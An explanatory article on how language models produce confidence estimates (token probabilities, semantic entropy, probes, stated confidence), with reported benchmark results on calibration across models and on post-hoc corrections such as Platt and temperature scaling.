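A milder rule replaces a diluted probability with the highest one that any smaller error could give. In the table, that would be 1.5% for errors of 100 or 800 metres. Judging by Hejduk and Snow's figures, this would add roughly one manoeuvre per spacecraft per year at the higher altitudes they studied and three or four at the lower ones. They think operators could probably absorb the extra manoeuvres.

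## Where do a language model's confidence estimates come from?

An operator who distrusts a collision probability can check the tracking data, but the agent that read that repair C is "95% sure" to work has only that sentence. The agent could get other confidence figures from the same model, and they might be very different. The software that runs the model can look up the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree, or prompt the model for a number, which is how the agent got its 95%. It can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

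| Source | What it measures | Cost | Access needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to use these words | Nothing beyond the answer | Token probabilities | Short wrong answers with near-certain tokens |
| Repeated samples | How much the meaning varies between answers | Several more answers, plus comparisons | Text only | The same wrong answer every time |
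| Stated confidence | What the model writes when asked | A few more tokens | Text only | Near-maximum figures for everything |
| Probe | Internal patterns that went with right answers in past cases | Labelled examples, then very little | Internal activity | New kinds of question |

An agent that stores only "confidence 0.95" can't tell later which of these it has.

### Probabilities of the answer's tokens

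The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Long answers therefore score lower just for being long, so most methods average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.68, or about 0.88 per token. The model computes these numbers anyway, but many commercial services don't reveal them.

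A small model's token probabilities can be useless as confidence estimates. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small models often answer a multiple-choice question without any reasoning, in two to five tokens, each with a probability above 99.9% whether or not the answer is right. In one example, a model with half a billion parameters answered "D" with apparent certainty when the right answer was B, but five repeated samples gave D, A, B, D and C.

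This result is slightly odd, because a model that gives D a probability above 99.9% should almost never produce another letter. Presumably the experimenters used different settings for the two measurements, or the text before the letter differed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, so a comparison with stated confidence depends on how the experimenter measured each. The agent therefore can't look up a single probability that the model gives to "repair C", only its probability after a particular prompt.

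### Semantic entropy

Repeated sampling avoids part of this problem, but the software has to recognise when two differently worded answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents the best-known method for this. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and semantic entropy measures this spread across meanings instead of wordings.

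Suppose that repair C consists of clearing a cache, and the agent asks the model what will fix the fault.

1. The software samples ten answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. A second language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. "Clear the cache" and "Emptying the cache should fix it" imply each other, so they go together. "Clear the cache and restart the database" implies "Clear the cache", but not the other way round, so it would start a new group. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group.
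3. It computes the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers.

| Meaning | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Restart the database | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Undo the last update | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.30 |

The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 if they all meant different things. Entropy calculated over exact wordings would be 3.32 bits if all ten were worded differently, even if every one recommended clearing the cache.

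Counting the answers is the simpler of two versions of this method. The other weights the answers by their token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well, and it needs only the text of the answers.

The 1.30 bits describe the question as a whole, so an agent that needs a figure for clearing the cache could instead use that group's share, 60%. But this share measures how often the model's answers recommend the repair, not how often the repair works.

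The method takes a fair amount of computation. The model has to generate extra answers, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers that all differ make 45 pairs, and the second model has to check each pair in both directions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling extra answers by training a probe to estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity.

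### How well semantic entropy finds errors

The original tests used models that are now old, such as Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy over wordings scored 0.691. A third method, which shows the model its sampled answers and takes the probability it gives to the main one being true, scored 0.698, and a probe scored 0.687. The probe did worse still on kinds of question missing from its training examples. Semantic entropy's main attraction is probably that it needs no such examples.

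Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to longer text, using 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written. Their software turned each claim into questions that the claim might answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three times, and measured how closely the new answers agreed with the claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

The grouping step can go wrong. The researchers asked a model when a television company had launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The software put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

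A more basic limit is that the method can only find errors that vary from sample to sample, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a model asked which protein a certain cancer drug targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. But if a popular forum post wrongly recommends clearing the cache, a model that learned from it may recommend this all ten times, and the entropy would be zero.

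On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a discrimination score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The experiment used five samples, generated with less randomness than the ten that Farquhar and colleagues used, so the result may slightly understate how well the method works. On questions with four fixed options, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy performed close to chance.

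*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared entropy with a probe on four small models from different families. Which method worked better on trivia questions depended on the model.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
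| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

Many of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero, so no entropy threshold could separate them. The probe still gave many of the wrong ones a higher risk. This matters most for systems that must keep their error rate low. On biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues could keep Ministral's error rate below 15% with entropy alone only if the system answered hardly any questions. Adding the probe's score to the entropy lowered the error rate they could reach. The combination helped in most of their tests, though not reliably on the hardest set of medical questions.

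### Probes

To train a probe, a developer collects questions the model has already answered, marks each answer right or wrong, and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token. The probe learns which weighted sum of these numbers best separates right answers from wrong ones. Running the trained probe takes almost no computation.

A probe can sometimes predict whether a model will succeed before the model has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe used the model's activations at the end of a programming prompt to predict whether its code would pass the tests, with a discrimination score of 0.881. Prompt length, which tends to increase with task difficulty, scored only 0.657 on its own.

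A probe that reads only the question has no access to the model's answer, so it estimates whether the model usually succeeds at similar questions. That estimate is more useful for deciding whether to ask the model at all than for judging a particular reply. The probe may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained such probes on trivia questions and found that they worked on several other question sets, but not on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

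Our repair agent would need a log of past faults that records whether the model's advice worked each time. It would also need access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

### Asking for a number

Stated confidence has neither of these requirements. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the model can write its confidence score in the same reply as the answer, so this method requires almost no extra computation and works with any model that writes text.

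The confidence figure a model states may carry little information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. A model can also give one answer with 100% confidence and then, when asked again, a different answer with 95%. The wording of the request also affects the figure. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared requests for a "probability", a "confidence" or a "certainty" on several scales, and found that larger models gave steadier figures.

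Part of the problem is that models use only a few round numbers. When the token probabilities are available, the software can average the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gave "90" a probability of 0.6 and "70" a probability of 0.4, the average is 82. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that this average ranks answers better than the written number does, without extra model calls.

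### When the model computes the number

A language model might work out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or it might compute something like confidence as it writes the answer and look that up later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a model from their employer, Google DeepMind.

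The test relies on the fact that a language model's computation at one token can draw on earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but never on later ones. At every token, the model passes its activations through a stack of layers, 62 in Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma a trivia question and its earlier answer, then a line break, then instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", ending with "Confidence:". The line break came before any request for a rating, so if Gemma worked out its confidence only on request, the activations there shouldn't contain a confidence signal that the rating later depends on.

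The activations at the line break do seem to contain a confidence signal. In the steering experiment, the researchers subtracted the average activations of 25 very unconfident cases from those of 25 very confident ones. Adding a small multiple of this difference at the line break raised Gemma's later confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but most strongly in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the signal moves from the line break to the colon. Changes of similar size at the token just after the line break had no effect.

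In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest rating. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25, while restoring the next token recovered none. Erasing the line break's activations and leaving the answer intact partly disrupted the ratings.

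Kumaran and colleagues swapped the line break's activations between questions to rule out the possibility that it only holds a copy of the answer, from which Gemma later computes a rating. When a question with a high rating received the activations from one with a low rating, its rating fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swaps in the other direction raised the rating. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which controlled for the disturbance caused by swapping itself.

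Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked path | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon reading the line break | about 21% |
| Line break reading the answer | about 20% |

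Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which is strong evidence against Gemma computing its confidence from scratch when asked. With the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect either. The signal probably travelled through the instructions in between, because blocking attention from *every* later token to the line break changed about 20% of ratings.

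Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stored confidence is the dominant mechanism, though not the only one. The evidence that Gemma stores a confidence signal is stronger than the evidence that this one store dominates. Most ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked the store, and restoring it brought back only a quarter of the lost confidence. However, stopping all later tokens from reading the last token of the answer changed 50% of ratings, and only 20% when the line break could still read it. Quite a lot of the information evidently passes through the line break.

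### What the stored signal contains

Gemma's stated confidence seems to draw on more than a summary of its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict it from six such summaries, including the average, the lowest and the first token's probability. Together these explained 10% of the variation, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. Steering the activations at the token just before the answer, which directly determine the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence.

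The researchers interpret this as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That may be right, but some of the extra 38% could be bias, so a signal that contains more than token probabilities isn't necessarily a better guide to the truth. On the same kind of trivia questions, Gemma's average token probability separated its right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than its stated confidence did (a score of 0.75 against 0.71).

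The main results held up with a 0–100 scale, with maths and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. They also mostly held up in Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Erasing the line break had no effect in Magistral Small, apparently because the written reasoning held the same information, especially near its end. All three models are open and have at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test small changes of wording or instructions to sound confident or unsure. It's therefore only a plausible guess that the largest commercial models work the same way. Because of how these models are designed, if a prompt asks for the confidence *before* the answer, the number can't draw on anything stored after the answer.

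Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) concluded in *ADVICE* that a model's stated confidence is nearly independent of its answer, which seems hard to reconcile with the findings above. They had Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B rate up to 30 different answers to the same question, and the ratings hardly changed from one answer to another.

The conflict may be smaller than it seems. Kumaran and colleagues lowered Gemma's confidence by replacing the answer with meaningless averages, and a model could detect that something is badly wrong with the answer without being able to distinguish between two plausible ones. Seo and colleagues used only answers that the model itself had generated, and some were probably rewordings of the same answer, which *should* get the same rating.

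### Components that inflate the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They asked Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions and had each model rate its own answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation, changing only that answer to the right one.

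They measured the model's leaning towards high numbers by comparing its scores for figures such as 80 and 90 with its scores for figures such as 10 and 20, before it wrote anything. They then selected the cases in which this leaning was sharply lower with the right answer inserted than with the model's own mistake. They compared the two versions to estimate how much each component contributed to the difference, and checked the estimates by replacing one component's output at a time.

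The most important components were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, they were mostly blocks that process each token separately, between layers 24 and 35 of 36. In Llama, the largest single effect came from an attention head, a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens, in layer 14 of 28. Within each model, largely the same components were important across three sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning towards high numbers.

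Zhao and colleagues then altered the top ten components for all questions. They either replaced the components' output with an average or subtracted part of the direction that raises confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best setting cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 49 points to 11 in Qwen and from 57 to 2 in Llama. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the gap fell less, from 28 to 19 in Qwen and from 17 to 7 in Llama.

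Most of these large improvements in calibration seem to come from simply lowering the stated confidence. Qwen's confidence on PopQA averaged 66%, about 49 points above its accuracy, so its accuracy was about 17%. A model that gave 17% confidence for every answer would have no gap between average confidence and accuracy, but its confidence wouldn't help identify errors. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and lower is better. Altering the components lowered Qwen's score from 0.43 to 0.13, which is only slightly better than the 0.14 or so that a constant 17% would score.

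In Llama, the setting with the smallest gap had a worse Brier score than a milder setting, so removing the last of the overconfidence probably also removed some useful information. Platt scaling, a standard correction that a developer fits to past confidence estimates and outcomes without changing the model's internals, left a smaller gap in all four cases that Zhao and colleagues compared. They don't claim a better remedy, and their study is more useful as evidence about the mechanism.

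The researchers' most revealing test examined what the components respond to. In one conversation, Qwen was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and answered "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". The researchers inserted different kinds of replacement into many such conversations and measured how much the leaning towards high numbers fell.

| Replacement answer | Example | Drop |
|---|---|---|
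| The truth | politician | 8.5 |
| The truth in other words | political leader | 8.2 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.7 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | 8.7 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whichever replacement was used. These components therefore raise the model's confidence in its own answer largely regardless of whether that answer is true. This could also explain the result of Seo and colleagues, whose models rated only their own answers.

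The test covers only cases the researchers chose because inserting the right answer lowered the model's confidence, so it doesn't show that the whole model is insensitive to the truth. In other cases, inserting the right answer raised confidence. Zhao and colleagues traced these cases separately and found that none of the top ten components matched those from the first group.

### Is a stated number only more text?

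Critics of stated confidence have a simple objection. As Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, put it, a model will say how confident it is if asked, but "the answer is more text". In their view, training on text teaches a model the ways people talk when they feel sure, but not how often such people turn out to be correct. (All three have ties to a company that builds the alternative they recommend, a model trained directly on numerical records.)

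A model's "95%" may still be informative, even though critics are right about how the model generates it. People trust the figure on a digital thermometer, which is only a pattern on a screen, because it changes with the temperature. Whether the critics' objection holds therefore depends on what makes the model's number change.

Kumaran and colleagues provide the best evidence against the strong version of the objection. Gemma's confidence number depends on a signal that forms before any request for a number, and it separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The experiments don't rule out that the signal is itself an imitation, predicting how sure a person would sound after giving that answer. An imitation would also beat chance, because people sound surer about easy questions and models get more of those right. To test for imitation, researchers would need questions that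 are easy for people but hard for the model, or the reverse.

The results of Zhao and colleagues support the critics, since the stated number is partly determined by a bias towards high figures that has little to do with the truth. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a related mismatch in three open models. One signal in the activations tracked accuracy and another tracked stated confidence, and the two were orthogonal, meaning that moving along one direction doesn't move along the other. The mismatch got worse when the models reasoned through a problem and stated their confidence at the same time. Calibration improved substantially when Miao and Ungar measured the accuracy signal and steered the stated number to match it, so the activations evidently contained better information about accuracy than the stated numbers did.

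The objection therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is empty, but it's a good reason not to take the number at face value. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that developers can calibrate the number from outside, using past cases, but they regard the need to do so as a defect of language models. This seems a fairly ordinary requirement for the repair agent, which relies on B's 90% only because somebody kept a log of 100 trials. The agent could keep a similar log of outcomes for the cases where the model gives 95% as its confidence.

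## How well does models' confidence match their accuracy?

An agent that logs confidence figures and outcomes still has to score the log, and common measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose three language models each rated their confidence in the same ten repairs, of which six worked and four failed.

- The constant model gave every repair 60%.
- The inflated model gave 95% to the six that worked and 85% to the four that failed.
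- The graded model gave 80% to five repairs, of which four worked, and 40% to the other five, of which two worked.

| Model | Signed gap | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | +0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Graded | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of this cancelling by sorting answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averaging the size of the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of answers there. The inflated model was 5 points too low on six repairs and 85 points too high on four, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

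The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of discrimination. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

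The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help an agent choose among the ten repairs. The inflated model has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score of the three, yet an agent that always took its highest-rated remaining repair would pick all the good ones before any bad one.

### What the Brier score mixes together

For answers grouped by stated confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

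Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *a*(1 − *a*)

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy *a*, so it is higher when the model separates good answers from bad. The last part depends only on how often the model is right. For the graded model the sum is 0 − 0.04 + 0.24, and for the inflated one it is 0.29 − 0.24 + 0.24. A developer who sees only the total can't tell whether to fix the confidence levels or the way they rank the answers. The last part also makes Brier scores hard to compare across tests, because a perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence gets 0.24 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.01 when it is right 99% of the time.

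A model gets its best expected Brier score only by stating each answer's true probability of being right. If that probability is *q* and the model states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. By contrast, a model can get a perfect ECE by stating its average accuracy every time. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure for this reason. It also warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a bin wide enough to hold both 85% and 95%, the inflated model's ECE would fall from 0.37 to 0.31.

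### Calibration before and after post-training

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the format was suitable. The models could also estimate whether their own proposed answers were true. A year later OpenAI published two calibration curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was below 0.01 after initial training on text and rose to about 0.07 after later training on feedback.

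A plausible explanation is that pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, and on a multiple-choice question the next token is the letter of the answer. Training on feedback rewards the answer that raters prefer and gives little reward for keeping any probability on the other letters.

The GPT-4 result concerned token probabilities, not stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarises later work as showing that stated confidence can be more reliable than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. But broad tests found that stated confidence was systematically too high and changed with the wording of the prompt, and that no method of asking for it was best in every setting.

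### ConfidenceBench

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models. They gave each model 200 four-option multiple-choice questions three times, asking for an answer and a probability. The questions are private so that models can't have seen them in training. They are split equally between spatial puzzles, calculations, questions that ask for particular words in well-known books, and questions the researchers call "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

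Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the average for a model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence, but guessing is an odd standard for a model that is usually right, because of the *a*(1 − *a*) term. The last column below gives the Brier score each model would have got by stating its own overall accuracy every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score if constant |
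|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

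Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than guessing but clearly better than a constant figure, so its confidence carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about the same by writing "69%" after every answer. Flash-Lite did far worse than that. Nearly all its confidence figures were close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

The near-tie at the top means less, because with 200 questions a difference of 0.002 between the best models and the human tester is far below the noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had a standard deviation of 0.012 from run to run. There was also only one human tester, a volunteer with internet access and exactly one minute per question. The tester's accuracies on the four kinds of question were 88%, 92%, 56% and 28%, which average 66%, not the 70.5% reported overall, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

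On the "unknowable" questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence, as if guessing, but they were right far more often than one time in four. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. It may equally mean that some of the questions weren't unknowable, perhaps because certain colours are more common for kiosks, or because a person inventing three wrong options makes them slightly less plausible than the truth. Either way, the effect on the models' scores was small, since stating 25% when the true rate is 40% adds only 0.15², or about 0.02, to the expected Brier score for that question.

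Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Newer models did not always do better than older ones. Flash-Lite, for example, came out after both of the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. This 9-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions, as the results for two OpenAI models show.

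| Question set | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy | o3: confidence | o3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (law-school entrance test) | 86% | 36% | 82% | 97% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 79% | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| Science questions | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles, where it was usually wrong, than on reading comprehension, where it was nearly always right. The model o3, which reasons at length before answering, was underconfident on all four sets.

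Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and they found it in people in the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, confidence drops less than accuracy does.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test whose questions differ in little else. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, then estimates how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the person's age and sex and the allowed error. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was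 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

Each model received a score for how fast its overconfidence rose as tasks got harder. A score of 0 means that confidence fell as fast as the chance of success, and 1 means that it hardly fell at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The six models marketed for chat averaged 0.73, and the five marketed for reasoning averaged 0.17. The reasoning models also had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the chat models.

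Some of the reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But memorisation can't fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.04 and a slope of 0.18.

The division into reasoning and chat models is less reliable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 count as reasoning models, but they got fewer than half of the logic puzzles right, with confidence of 81% and 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model, but it was right 97% of the time and about as confident. Presumably the two Claude models ran with extended reasoning off and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with reasoning on. If so, the averages may understate the benefit of reasoning, at least on logic puzzles. But reasoning doesn't always improve calibration.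 *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem, and on logic questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially worse calibrated afterwards.

### Newer models

Developers have since released stronger models than any in these two comparisons, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers a longer period. When the exam came out in early 2025, models got less than 10% of its questions right, with calibration errors above 80 points. The model now at the top of the leaderboard gets 55% right, with an error of 39 points. This version of calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root.

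Most of that improvement could have happened without any change in stated confidence. A model that always stated 90% would have an error of 82 points if it got 8% right, and 35 points if it got 55% right. Comparing the second- and third-placed models is more informative, because both get about 46% right but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points. This kind of calibration error is never smaller than average confidence minus accuracy, so the second model's average confidence can't be above about 67%, well below the 90% or so that was typical at the start. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already reported much lower errors in those two reasoning models than in their predecessors.

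The exam is also deliberately hard, because its makers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had got wrong. Questions chosen this way will include many on which models tend to be confidently wrong.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested confidence on unsolved problems. In August 2026 they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers removed 13 entries that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. Of the remaining 87, the model settled nine, and a computer checked the proofs. Its stated probabilities added up to about 54 expected successes.

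| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by stating 10% for every conjecture. But its ranking would have helped a mathematician choose which conjectures to attempt. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model settled 24% of the 17 conjectures it had rated highest, against 7% of the rest. With only nine successes, the ranking's quality is uncertain, and by a standard formula the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

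Some of the overconfidence comes from how the model made the list. It searched a whole field for problems it rated above 50%, so it was bound to collect many it had overrated, which is the optimizer's curse again. The gap would probably be smaller for conjectures somebody else had picked, but selection seems unlikely to explain all 51 points.

On more ordinary work, two models of similar strength can differ a lot in calibration. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant files in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 98.5%, but 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence to 97 answers, of which 95% were right, and lower confidence to the other 26, of which 69% were right.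 The automatic grader rejected some correct answers in unexpected formats, so both models were probably a little better calibrated than this.

More accurate models aren't always better calibrated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than the previous Opus model, but it made slightly more false factual claims.

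### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A developer can leave the model as it is and correct its figures using past outcomes. Suppose the log holds 100 replies with 95% confidence, of which 70 were right, and 100 with 80% confidence, of which 50 were right. Platt scaling first converts each confidence *p* into log-odds, *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives 2.94 for 95% and 1.39 for 80%. It then finds the numbers *a* and *b* for which this formula best fits the outcomes:

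corrected confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*))

Here *a* = 0.54 and *b* = −0.75 fit almost exactly. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a single number *T*. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is therefore Platt scaling with *b* fixed at 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The best *T* for this log is about 4.4.

| Stated confidence | Right in the log | After Platt scaling | After temperature scaling |
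|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| 90% | no cases | 61% | 62% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 58% |

The "95% sure" for repair C therefore becomes 70%, so C ranks below A and B, whose Laplace scores are 75% and 89%.

Temperature scaling fits worse because it can't move a figure from one side of 50% to the other. Lowering 80% to 50% would take an infinite *T*, which would also turn 95% into 50%. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that when language models revised computer code, temperature scaling gave an ECE up to 0.19 higher than Platt scaling, although temperature scaling did better in some settings.

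Neither method improves the ranking. Platt scaling could make the inflated model from the first table almost perfect, because its ranking was already perfect, but it could not improve the constant one. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested temperature scaling on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered Gemma-31B's ECE and Brier score, but barely changed its AUROC and corrected none of its wrong answers.

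### When the questions change

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) argues that a correction to a model's confidence should keep working on new questions of the same kind. It may not work on other kinds. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the best temperature as highly specific to the data that produced it, so that each new set of questions needs its own temperature.

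Because of the hard-easy effect, a correction fitted to one task can make a model's confidence less accurate on another. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o's average confidence was 86% and its accuracy 36%, so a developer might subtract 2.35 from the log-odds of its confidence to close the gap. On reading comprehension, where its average confidence was 79% and its accuracy 93%, the same correction would lower its confidence to about 27%, which is 66 points too low instead of 14. This is a rough estimate because it treats the averages as if they were single answers.

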